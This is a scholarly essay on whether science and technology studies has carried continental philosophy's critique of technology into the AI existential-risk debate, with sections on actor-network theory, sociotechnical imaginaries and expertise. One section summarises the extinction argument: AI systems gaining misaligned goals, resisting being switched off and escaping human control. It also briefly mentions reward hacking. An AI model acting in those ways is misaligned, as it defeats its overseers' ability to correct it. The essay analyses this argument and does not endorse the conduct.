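# Science and technology studies between continental philosophy and the debate on AI risk

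## What science and technology studies is, and what a go-between would have to do

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how scientific facts and technologies are made, accepted and used in society. Most STS scholars are sociologists, historians, anthropologists or philosophers. Some of their best-known ideas draw on continental philosophy, the mainly French and German traditions that run from Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger through critical theory to Michel Foucault, Michel Serres and Gilles Deleuze. Since about 2014, STS scholars have also written about AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future.

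STS therefore stands between two groups with little shared vocabulary. The first is philosophers who distrust technical thinking as such. The second is researchers in AI safety (research and policy work on preventing harm from AI), especially the community that grew up around catastrophic risk. STS could in principle carry a critique from the philosophers to the researchers. To judge whether it has, one needs to know what each group believes and what counts as carrying an idea.

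### Science and technology studies

STS took shape in the 1970s out of two streams that shared an abbreviation. *An Introduction to Science and Technology Studies* (Sismondo 2010) describes the first, "Science, Technology, and Society", as a reform project whose members wanted technical decisions to serve democratic and egalitarian ends. Many of them shared the concerns of scientists who had campaigned against nuclear weapons. The second, "Science and Technology Studies", was philosophically more radical and treated research itself as a social activity that outsiders could observe and explain. The two have since blended. Their main professional association, the Society for Social Studies of Science, dates from 1975 and has published four large handbooks since 1977, which *Science and Technology in Society* (Boudia and Peerbaye 2025) recommends to newcomers.

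Both streams challenged the familiar view that scientists use a fixed method to choose between theories by testing them against nature, and that technology simply applies the results. Thomas Kuhn had already undermined that view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work inside a paradigm, a past achievement that gives them problems, methods and standards, and that they tolerate results that do not fit until these accumulate into a crisis. In the 1970s a group at Edinburgh went further and proposed to explain true beliefs by the same kinds of cause as false ones. STS scholars still ask the questions that follow from this. How did a claim turn into a fact? Whom did its backers have to convince, and with what instruments and money? Whose knowledge counted, and which other designs were abandoned?

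*Laboratory Life* (1979), by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, is the classic example. Latour spent nearly two years in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, observing its staff as an anthropologist would observe a village. Part of the book follows TRF, a substance through which the brain triggers the release of another hormone. Early papers mentioned it guardedly, as something that one group had reported or that might exist. As tests and chemical analyses accumulated, researchers dropped these qualifications. In 1969 two rival teams determined its chemical structure, and soon other laboratories were using TRF as an ordinary reagent. Latour and Woolgar argued that agreement on a fact has a history of work behind it, not that the researchers had made the hormone up. They also argued that saying "nature settled the matter" describes the end of that work without explaining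 it.

Scientists have often heard this as an attack. Pierre-Benoît Joly, a contributor to Boudia and Peerbaye's volume, observes that many of them hope for help in getting the public to accept science. STS instead analyses their own practice, and it is often accused of relativism. Sismondo concedes that the crudest statements of social construction give the material world no role in producing knowledge, but adds that almost all work in the field is subtler. The friction matters here because it predates any dispute about AI. An AI researcher who learns that an STS scholar has studied "the construction of" a risk may well assume that the scholar means the risk is unreal.

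### The continental worry about technology

The philosophers' complaint was broader. Heidegger argued in "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954) that modern technology is fundamentally a way of seeing in which everything, including rivers and forests, appears as a stock of resources awaiting use. The French thinker Jacques Ellul defined "technique", in a passage Sismondo quotes, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency"; a society that accepts it lets efficiency govern one domain of life after another. The Frankfurt School, the circle of German critical theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, held that reason had been reduced to the calculation of means, and Herbert Marcuse added in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that industrial society shapes the very wants it then satisfies. These thinkers disagreed about a great deal, especially politics,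 but they all worried that technical thinking narrows what people are able to see and to want. Malfunction was a side issue for them because they thought a technology that works perfectly could do the same damage.

As Sismondo reads them, Heidegger and Ellul took modern technology to be applied science with one overall character. STS scholars mostly reject both parts of this view. They hold that technology has no essence, and that particular people made particular devices under circumstances that could have gone otherwise. As a go-between, STS would therefore bring to the debate on AI risk a version of continental ideas about technology that it had revised before AI came up.

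### The argument for extinction and its opponents

The case for taking AI extinction seriously has several versions. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Companies and states will build AI systems that plan and act in the world as well as people do, and later better, because such systems are useful and rivals are building them too.
2. Nobody knows how to state everything that people care about as an objective for a machine. A system trained on a measurable stand-in may end up with a goal that misses what its developers intended.
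3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gather resources and to resist being switched off.
4. If the system plans better than the people overseeing it, their attempts to correct it may fail, and they lose control.
5. The loss could be permanent, and a world arranged around some other goal need not have room for human beings.

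Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and the second step is a prediction that this will be hard. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the argument to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argues that work on alignment has to come first because the outcomes of superintelligence range from wonderful to catastrophic. Yudkowsky goes further and expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and kill everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell restated the argument for his own field in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split it into separate premises so that readers could assign a probability to each. Engineers turned parts of it into research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five, including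 reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the task.

AI safety is wider than this argument. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, gathered by November 2023, and sorted the risks in them into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on messy data. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, included work on whether an agent would accept correction. The review left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about extinction takes place, so it is better evidence of what the journals contain than of what the community worries about.

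The other wing of the debate, usually called AI ethics, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause: biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing, poor treatment of workers, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The two wings clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers trying to reduce the harms of AI, who objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over actual ones. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which holds that devoting attention,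 talent and money to an improbable catastrophe takes them away from people, often from marginalised groups, whom AI is hurting now.

Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without adequate reasons, and that if the danger is real, fixing only today's harms is like tidying the deck of a sinking ship. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree mainly about probabilities. People in the safety camp generally expect continued progress to eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control. Their opponents consider this negligibly likely for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Most of the quarrel over resources depends on this disagreement, since someone who puts the chance at one in ten and someone who puts it near zero will not agree on a budget, even with goodwill on both sides. Bristow and colleagues also insist that the two camps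 are partly caricatures and that many people hold views from both.

Bristow and colleagues name STS, together with critical theory, among the sources of the ethics side of this dispute, and so do Roytburg and Miller. They describe the outlook of AI ethics as sociotechnical, meaning that it analyses technology, people and institutions as one system. On that view, a biased hiring tool reflects the history in its data and the firm that bought it, and adjusting its objective will not be enough to fix it. Because of this link to AI ethics, a safety researcher is likely to see an STS argument as coming from the other camp. Another obstacle is what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, the complaint that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

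Two counts of the literature suggest that the two wings have little contact. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same wing. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the wings. However, their sorting by keyword is rough, and the same method classifies 51% of researchers with two or more papers as mixed.

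Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade how far each of 3,555 papers from both fields engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 politely acknowledged the other field but continued separately, 59 tried to build on shared problems, and 32 tried to discredit the other field. The 95.4% figure needs some care, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal but give their lowest grade to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a paper on image classifiers may have no reason to. Both studies compare safety with ethics, and neither counts STS ideas separately, so they measure the gap between those two fields but don't show whether anyone from STS has worked across both.

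### Intermediaries and mediators

In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour divides whatever connects one thing to another into intermediaries and mediators. An intermediary transports meaning or force without changing it, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output. A mediator transforms what it carries, which makes its output hard to predict from its input.

Whether something is an intermediary or a mediator does not depend on how complicated it is. A working computer is an intermediary despite its thousands of parts, while a banal conversation can be a mediator, because feelings and opinions may change at any moment. A thing can also change from one to the other. A computer becomes a mediator when it breaks down, and a distinguished academic panel is an intermediary when it merely approves a decision made elsewhere.

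Latour illustrates the difference between intermediaries and mediators with silk and nylon. A sociologist may treat the two fabrics as signs of a class difference that exists without them, with silk for the refined and nylon for everyone else. The cloth is then an intermediary, and any other sign would have done. But the feel and shine of the materials, and the chemistry and manufacturing behind them, may have helped create the difference. In that case the cloth is a mediator, and an account that leaves it out misses part of the cause. Latour thinks mediators are the normal case and faithful intermediaries are rare, so a sociologist who finds one has to explain what extra work keeps it faithful.

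If he is right, nobody should expect a continental critique to pass through STS and reach AI safety intact. Change along the way is the ordinary result and no proof of failure. What one can ask is what kind of change took place, and whether anything arrived at all. For any STS concept that scholars have brought to the AI debate, that comes down to four questions:

1. Does the concept have a continental root?
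2. What have scholars used it to claim about AI risk?
3. Did AI safety researchers use it or answer it?
4. What changed or dropped out on the way?

A continental thinker should count as a root of STS only if an STS author acknowledges the debt or the historical record supports it. Similar ideas are weak evidence of a debt, since many people have criticized the pursuit of efficiency without reading Ellul.

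A scholar who shows that extinction warnings bring in funding has learned something about the people who issue them, but this leaves open whether advanced AI would escape human control. Someone could accept the finding and still believe all five steps of the argument. Safety researchers have some reason to ignore a critic who draws conclusions about AI from findings about the people who warn of it, and less reason to ignore one who finds a weak step in the argument.

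The third question is about uptake, which means evidence that safety researchers used, cited or answered an STS idea. Hostile replies count, as do technical papers that borrow a term for purposes its inventor would dislike. Silence is hard to interpret because the literature is so divided that an unanswered critique may not have been read. If a safety researcher reaches a similar conclusion independently, that is not evidence that STS carried an idea into the debate on AI risk.

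The last question calls for the most judgement. Suppose an STS scholar takes from Heidegger the idea that technical thinking hides whatever it cannot treat as a resource. A safety team reads the scholar and decides to consult a wider range of people before it fixes a system's objective. The team now has a procedure it can use immediately, but the procedure leaves out Heidegger's point that the habit of turning everything into an objective is the problem. Even a perfectly aligned system would trouble him. This omission is a loss unless the team's version of the idea still gives it a reason to doubt something it had taken for granted.

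## Which STS ideas came from continental philosophy

STS could pass a continental critique on to AI safety researchers only if its own concepts had absorbed one. Three concepts that scholars have since applied to AI risk can be checked for this, because their inventors left a record of whom they had read. Actor-network theory (ANT) explains outcomes by tracing associations among people and things, and counts both as actors. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future, attainable through technology, that people perform in public and anchor in institutions. The sociology of expectations studies how promises and fears about a technology shape its funding, research and regulation.

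Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who study how particular technologies shape perception, draw openly on Martin Heidegger. Other STS ideas have sources outside continental philosophy. David Collingridge, known for a dilemma about when to control a technology, drew on Karl Popper, and David Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### Actor-network theory

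Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed actor-network theory (ANT) in the late 1970s and the 1980s. According to Lezaun's *Actor-Network Theory* (2017), they openly borrowed two terms from French sources, "translation" from the philosopher Michel Serres and "actant" from A. J. Greimas, who worked in semiotics, the study of signs and meaning.

Callon took the term "translation" from Serres, who had been reading information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect channels. Serres thought that communication both transmits a signal and distorts it, and that the distortion creates a new relation between sender and receiver. In a 1986 article, Callon described how a few marine biologists tried to establish scallop farming in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. They needed the larvae to attach themselves to collectors, the fishermen to leave the young stock alone, and their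 colleagues to accept the results, while currents and parasites interfered. To the extent that they succeeded, they could speak for both scallops and fishermen, and they changed what each was taken to want. Callon called such shifts translations. The arrangement did not last, because fishermen raided the protected bed and the biologists could no longer claim to represent them.

Serres used "translation" for what happens to a message, whereas Callon used it for how someone gains authority to act for others. Callon and Latour had already defined it in 1981 to include intrigue, persuasion and violence. This added to Serres's idea, since a theory of noisy channels does not explain who becomes the spokesman. The 1974 volume that gave ANT this central term also contains Serres's essay on what he called thanatocracy, a fusion of science, industry and military strategy with the power to destroy humanity.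 Callon did not need this idea for his study of scallops, but the founders of ANT also left Serres's alarm about human extinction out of their theory.

Greimas analysed stories by the roles in them and identified six, which he called actants: subject and object, sender and receiver, helper and opponent. The helper can be a magic sword as well as a friend. The term suited Callon and Latour, who wanted a word for anything that acts, without deciding beforehand whether it was human. In *The Pasteurization of France* (1984), Latour went through three scientific journals published between 1870 and 1919, listed the entities the writers mentioned and followed the connections they drew between them. In his account, "Pasteur" was the centre of an alliance of microbes, farmers, hygienists and politicians.

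Greimas's method describes who does what within a text, whether the text is factual or a fairy tale. In *The Pasteurization of France*, Latour applied it to historical records. He denied that he was writing history, but, as Lezaun points out, the book seems to explain how the real Louis Pasteur rose to power. The historian Simon Schaffer objected that Latour had revived the image of Pasteur as a miracle-worker that he meant to dispel. Latour had used a technique for reading stories to make a claim about what acts in the world, which requires evidence that reading a story does not.

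The evidence mainly shows that actor-network theory (ANT) resembles Gilles Deleuze's philosophy. In a 1997 lecture, Latour listed four faults in the theory's name: the words "actor", "network" and "theory", and the hyphen. He likened the network to the rhizome, the rootstock without a centre that Deleuze and Félix Guattari used as a model of thought, and endorsed a colleague's suggestion that "actant-rhizome ontology" would be a more exact name. Casper Bruun Jensen's chapter in Blok and Farías's *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020) takes its title from the still open question of whether that name would be better. Latour acknowledged the likeness almost twenty years after the theory began, so it does not by itself show that ANT got the network from Deleuze.

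ANT also draws heavily on the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Latour wrote in *Reassembling the Social* that one could fairly describe ANT as "half Garfinkel and half Greimas". Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make everyday situations orderly and intelligible. He told sociologists to watch how people produce the context of their actions instead of supplying a context for them. Garfinkel had read the phenomenologist Alfred Schutz, which links him distantly to Husserl, but ANT took from Garfinkel a rule for doing fieldwork.

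That rule set ANT against a kind of critical theory. Latour and Woolgar dropped the word "social" from the subtitle of *Laboratory Life* in its second edition, and in 1992 Callon and Latour wrote that they had "never been interested in giving a social explanation of anything". Lezaun observes that in Paris this directly challenged Pierre Bourdieu, who explained taste and belief by people's positions in a structure of power. ANT did draw on French thought, through a theorist of communication and a theorist of narrative, but it did not take its method from the Frankfurt School or Heidegger.

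### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, developed the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries with Sang-Hyun Kim. They set out an early version in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal written with Stefan Sperling for a project that was to run from July 2007 to June 2009 and compare the United States, South Korea and Germany. The proposal draws on Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek philosopher who worked in Paris, for the idea that imagination produces the shared meanings by which people interpret society. It also draws on Benedict Anderson, a scholar of nationalism, for the link between imagination and belonging to a political community, and on Edward Said, who had shown how imagination constructs "the Other". It cites the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor to support the claim that imagination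 is an organised practice and helps to make social order.

The proposal acknowledges each of these influences in about a clause. It presents the new term as an elaboration of "technoscientific imaginaries", the title of a 1995 collection by the anthropologist George Marcus. When Jasanoff and Kim published the concept in *Containing the Atom* (2009), their reference list again included Castoriadis, Anderson and Taylor, along with Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, but it had many more works on nuclear policy and South Korean politics. Of the first three, only Castoriadis is clearly a continental philosopher. Taylor wrote in English but worked from Hegel, Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Anderson was a historian of Southeast Asia who borrowed some of his ideas about time from the German critic Walter Benjamin.

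Anderson argued that a nation is an imagined community because its members think of themselves as one people even though they will never meet most of the others. Jasanoff and colleagues applied this idea to Hwang Woo-Suk, a South Korean scientist who had fabricated results on cloned human embryos. In one poll, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it possessed the "indigenous technology". Foreign observers called this nationalism, but Jasanoff and colleagues read it as a sign that many South Koreans saw the research as part of their country's future, and so judged the scandal by what the country stood to lose.

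Jasanoff thought earlier theorists had neglected science and technology. In the introduction to her and Kim's *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), she complains that many accounts of how technology develops "still treat the material apart from the social", a line quoted in a 2017 review for the British Society for Literature and Science. Her and Kim's main change to the concept of the imaginary was to include technology in it. They also made imaginaries plural. In 2009 they tied them to nations, and by 2015 they allowed that companies, professions and social movements could hold them too.

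Castoriadis is the clearest example of what STS lost in borrowing from continental philosophy. He held that every society creates itself through meanings, such as God, that nothing outside it dictates, and that most societies then forget that they did so. He thought the central meaning of modern capitalism was the unlimited expansion of rational mastery, which he regarded as a delusion. Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that it had to contain. The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development". It put the promotion of science for economic growth into the 1972 constitution, and in 1975 it limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. Even after two increases, to 50 billion won by 2001, the limit remained far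 below the American total of $10 billion.

Castoriadis could have read both policies as the same pursuit of mastery, a similarity that a comparison between countries can easily miss. But Jasanoff and Kim's claims can be tested against laws, speeches and budgets, which is much harder to do with a claim about the imaginary of capitalism as a whole. They kept Castoriadis's idea that societies live by collective imagination but dropped his judgement on what the modern West had imagined.

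### The sociology of expectations

Of the three, the sociology of expectations has the weakest connection to continental philosophy. Audétat's *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022) traces it to Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar who studied science policy and funding agencies, and Harro van Lente, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Rip at the University of Twente. Van Lente described a promise-requirement cycle, in which researchers promise results and receive money and a period of protection. Their sponsors later require something in return, and if the result is convincing enough, the cycle repeats. Rip and van Lente were trying to understand how research agendas form, which is a standard problem in innovation studies.

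British sociologists of medicine and biotechnology joined them. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urged their colleagues to study what people do with predictions instead of making predictions themselves. They interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Most remembered an earlier time of greater confidence. Those close to laboratory research expected stem cells to disappoint in the same way, while some potential users of the research thought stem cells would be different. Brown and Michael called such accounts performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. For example, a scientist who warns that stem cells will go the way of xenotransplantation makes it harder for stem-cell researchers to win allies.

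The term "performative" comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who observed that someone who says "I promise" thereby makes a promise. It sounds French to many readers because Jacques Derrida wrote about it and Judith Butler made it famous. Where Brown and Michael use the idea, they refer to Latour and Law on networks, so any continental element probably reached them through actor-network theory (ANT). Another precursor is the American sociologist Robert Merton. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) cites his 1948 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies in its notes.

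The same notes include *Futures Past* by the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. He contrasted a "space of experience", the past as people still carry it with them, with a "horizon of expectation", the future as they anticipate it. In his account the two drew apart in Europe from about the middle of the eighteenth century, when people began to expect a future unlike anything they had known. This fits the sociology of expectations well, but researchers in that field seem to have come across Koselleck along the way and found him congenial, rather than taken the idea from him. Borup and colleagues cited him thirteen years after van Lente's thesis, and Brown and Michael do not cite him at all. "Expectation" was also already a term in the economics of innovation. Nathan Rosenberg published "On Technological Expectations" in 1976, and Borup and colleagues cite that as well.

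Brown and Michael borrowed directly from the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote about speed as a form of military and political domination and worried that acceleration leaves no time for deliberation. They quote his remark that "if time is money, then speed is power" from an English-language introduction to his work, and use it to help explain why competing firms stake their claims ever further into the future. They keep his point about competition but not his fear that speed destroys politics. Their milder concern is that entrepreneurs profit from early rises in share value while investors, patients and public bodies bear the later losses, and that nothing obliges the entrepreneurs to keep their promises.

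The Expectations Network's contacts and workshop topics confirm that it was some way from Heidegger. It listed contacts at Twente, York, a Danish national laboratory, a Swiss institute for environmental science and the innovation studies department at Utrecht. At its June 2003 workshop in Utrecht, *Expectations in Science & Technology*, the participants discussed genomics, nanotechnology and fuel cells. They also held a session on "quality control of expectations", an aim that assumes some promises are worth making.

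### Latour against Heidegger

STS scholars could draw on continental authors, as in ANT and the work on imaginaries, and still be hostile to continental criticism of technology. Latour attacked Heidegger in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991). Heidegger had tied his worry about technology to the broader claim that Western thought has forgotten the question of Being, or what it means for anything to be at all. Latour replied that nobody has forgotten Being.

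Latour's reply to Heidegger rests on the main thesis of *We Have Never Been Modern*. He argues that moderns in practice produce mixtures of nature, politics and technique, such as the hole in the ozone layer. In theory, however, they separate pure nature from pure society and declare technology to be pure instrumental control. Critics such as Heidegger believe the theory. They hear engineers talk of mastery and conclude that the engineers have achieved it. But a laboratory or a power station, observed closely, is full of people, arguments, loyalties and compromises. Latour also turns one of Heidegger's own stories against him. Visitors were disappointed to find Heraclitus warming himself at a stove, and he told them that there were gods there too. Heidegger retold this with approval, yet in Latour's view he would not look for Being in a hydroelectric plant.

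The argument works well against the belief that technology has a single character everywhere. It less clearly refutes Heidegger, who said that the essence of technology is nothing technological. He was describing how things appear to people, and things can appear as resources however much negotiation is involved. ANT's vocabulary gives him some support, since in Callon's and Latour's case studies scientists enlist scallops and microbes as allies and subject them to trials of strength. A Heideggerian could read this as describing a world in which everything is there to be used.

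Latour later became less hostile to Heidegger. In "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" (2004) he took up Heidegger's notion of a thing as a gathering. Heidegger had applied it only to objects such as a handmade jug and denied that the products of modern technology were things in this sense. Latour extended it to scientific and technical objects, which removed the contrast that had made it a criticism of technology.

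### Winner against the constructivists

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in 1980 that some technologies favour or even require particular distributions of power. His 1993 paper "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" criticised the social constructivists, who explained a technology's form by the groups that had an interest in it. Their best-known example was Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle. Young men valued the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and daring, others found it dangerous, and the low-wheeled design prevailed once enough groups agreed that it solved their problems.

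Winner respected the detail of such studies but objected that they stopped when the design was settled and covered little of what the technology then did to people. An analyst who follows the relevant groups will also tend to miss people who had no say, and alternatives that nobody powerful ever raised. The constructivists also did not look beneath the interests of particular groups for deeper patterns of the kind Marx and Ellul claimed to find. Winner thought their worst fault was the lack of any moral or political standard, because they showed that people interpret a technology in different ways but declined to ask which interpretation was right.

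Bijker answered the general charge in his 1995 book on bicycles, Bakelite and light bulbs. He argued that if a technology could have turned out otherwise, its form is a matter of choice and therefore of politics, and that people who think it inevitable will not contest it. This is a good reason to study contingency, but it does not answer Winner's last complaint, because someone who learns that a decision is open still needs grounds for making it.

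Winner's criticism fits STS in the 1980s better than the field as a whole. He belonged to STS himself, and Jasanoff and Kim cite his work on the politics of artefacts in the 2009 article. In their proposal with Sperling, they had promised to move beyond descriptive case studies to a more normative analysis. Lezaun likewise says that ANT grew into an explicit political theory. Jasanoff and colleagues' questions about innovation policy include who wins, who loses and how the public should have a say in technical decisions. Those questions come from democratic theory, not from the continental critics of technology, and governments could in principle answer them by changing their procedures.

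## The warnings of 2014 to 2018 and the question of who is an expert

Sheila Jasanoff and her colleagues ask how the public should have a say in technical decisions. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worried that STS had no account of where the public's right to participate ends. Vassilis Galanos, then a doctoral student in STS at Edinburgh, used the theory from their paper, "The Third Wave of Science Studies", in an early STS study of AI as an existential threat.

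### Competence to speak

Collins and Evans accepted that scientists settle disputes partly by social means and that outsiders sometimes know things the scientists have missed. This left the question of how many other people should take part in technical judgements, which they called the problem of extension. They thought STS scholars should say who deserves the label "expert" as well as describe how people acquire it.

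Collins and Evans proposed two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to advance a field themselves, with or without credentials. The pair's example was a group of Cumbrian sheep farmers, whose knowledge of grazing was wrongly ignored by government scientists after the Chernobyl accident. People with interactional expertise can discuss a field intelligently with its practitioners but could not do the work. Collins acquired this kind of expertise by studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He answered technical questions so well that most of the physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his.

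The link to continental philosophy here is a dispute between the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Collins. Dreyfus drew on Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that expertise rests on bodily skill, and that computers would therefore fall short of it. Collins, who owes more to Wittgenstein, replied that a person can learn a field's language by talking with its members, without doing what they do.

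In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, Collins also separates expertise from being right. He follows the rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way, and treats expertise as membership of a community that has trained the person, so an expert can be wrong and an outsider can be right.

### Hawking, Musk and the policy documents

Collins and Evans mostly compared scientists with lay people. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) examined people whose authority came from a different field. He called them "expanding experts", and later defined them as core scientists who use the prestige of their own domain to become spokespersons in another. In the 2019 article, the term also covered entrepreneurs. He wrote that their expertise elsewhere was undeniable but their knowledge of AI was questionable.

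In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *The Independent*, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history", as Nerlich (2023) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared the same year. In October Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Bill Gates later agreed. Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). At the opening of a Cambridge research centre in 2016, Hawking warned again that AI could be catastrophic.

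Galanos traces the effect of such statements on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. In his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he adds that proposals for regulating AI and robotics in 2016 often cited Hawking by name. The Belgian liberal politician Guy Verhofstadt also invoked Hawking when he described the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Why Europe should lead the way on AI and robotics* (2017). The first draft of that resolution had warned that AI might surpass human intellect within decades and endanger the survival of the species. The adopted text kept only the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect in the long term.

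A citation shows that officials noticed Hawking, but they may have used his name to lend prestige to a policy they already favoured. Experts were also more involved in Britain than Galanos's phrase "overall absence of experts" suggests. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a parliamentary meeting where Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the White House, spoke beside Bostrom. Bryson (2018) objected to parts of Bostrom's talk and argued that many sudden advances in a row are best treated as gradual change. She also testified to the House of Lords committee on AI. In 2018, after four years of newspaper coverage of the famous names, that committee concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* quotes this judgement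 and attacks it.

The warnings also had specialist backers from the start, including Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. In the thesis, Galanos describes Russell's work with Hawking as an alliance between a famous non-specialist and a supporter from the technical community. Galanos sees the same pattern in 2019, when the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote about AI with Eric Schmidt of Google and a computer scientist. That may well be how such articles came about. But if he counts specialists who share the worry as allies of the outsiders, no specialist's agreement could show that the worry also arose within the field.

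### Twenty-five specialists

Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2020 because he thought the people who build AI had been missing from the debate. His theoretical reason was the "certainty trough" described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in which people who produce technical knowledge see its weak points, while those who promote or use it without producing it are much surer of it. Nineteen of the 25 belonged to a research centre run by two universities in the same city, and they recommended most of the others. Nine were professors, four were women, and 16 reported strong ties to industry.

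The specialists' main point of agreement was that they had no shared view of what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They said hype harmed their work because it led people to expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many also admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to win grants, which connects the thesis to research on how expectations steer funding. Galanos distinguishes "romantic" researchers, who want to advance AI as a science, from those who treat hype as a chance to raise money and adjust their proposals to government priorities.

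He organises these findings around definitions, promises and funding, so they provide little evidence of how likely the 25 thought extinction was. But they are relevant to his 2019 proposal to bring AI experts into policymaking as a remedy, because experts who oversell to funders may also oversell to ministers. And if practitioners cannot agree on what AI is, it is hard to apply Collins and Evans's test, which requires saying who is inside the domain.

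The thesis also includes Yann LeCun's explanation of why specialists had stayed quiet. LeCun, who developed the networks now common in image recognition, suggested in response to a 2018 article by Kissinger that serious scientists avoid speculating about the future to protect their credibility. He thought that people used to holding power then fill the gap, and that they worry about robots taking over because they are used to taking over themselves. Other specialists did speak up, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who criticised Musk in 2017 for wanting to regulate a danger that nobody could foresee.

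### The experts sign

Galanos could reasonably say in 2018 that most of the famous people warning of extinction had never built an AI system. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the work behind modern neural networks and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Hinton had left Google that month and begun warning about the technology.

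By 2023 some of the outsiders had become more cautious in their claims than the insiders. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that June that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring about the death of humanity. Lack of expertise therefore no longer explains who gives the warnings, even if it did in 2014. Expertise cannot settle whether the warnings are right either, since LeCun is as expert as Hinton and Bengio and rejects their conclusion.

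A defender of Galanos could answer that Hinton is an expanding expert himself, because someone who knows how to train a network need not know how a society would cope with machines that out-plan it. That is fair, but it applies equally to LeCun, Brooks and the 25 specialists in the thesis. To apply Collins and Evans's test, one must first decide which domain the claim about extinction belongs to. If it belongs to machine learning, Hinton qualifies and Bostrom has at most interactional expertise, but if it belongs to the study of how advanced systems might escape control, Bostrom qualifies and many professors of machine learning do not. In 2014 nobody could have had hands-on experience of a machine that out-planned its overseers, so contributory expertise in the second domain meant skill in arguing about hypothetical systems, and people who doubt that this skill exists will not accept anyone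 as an expert in it.

Later researchers have attributed the warnings' persuasive power to the threat itself. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* extends Max Weber's idea of charisma from people to dangers, with Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, as the chief example. On this account, a vivid threat can distort judgement even when the person describing it is well qualified. This fits the warnings of 2023 better than the explanation based on expanding expertise.

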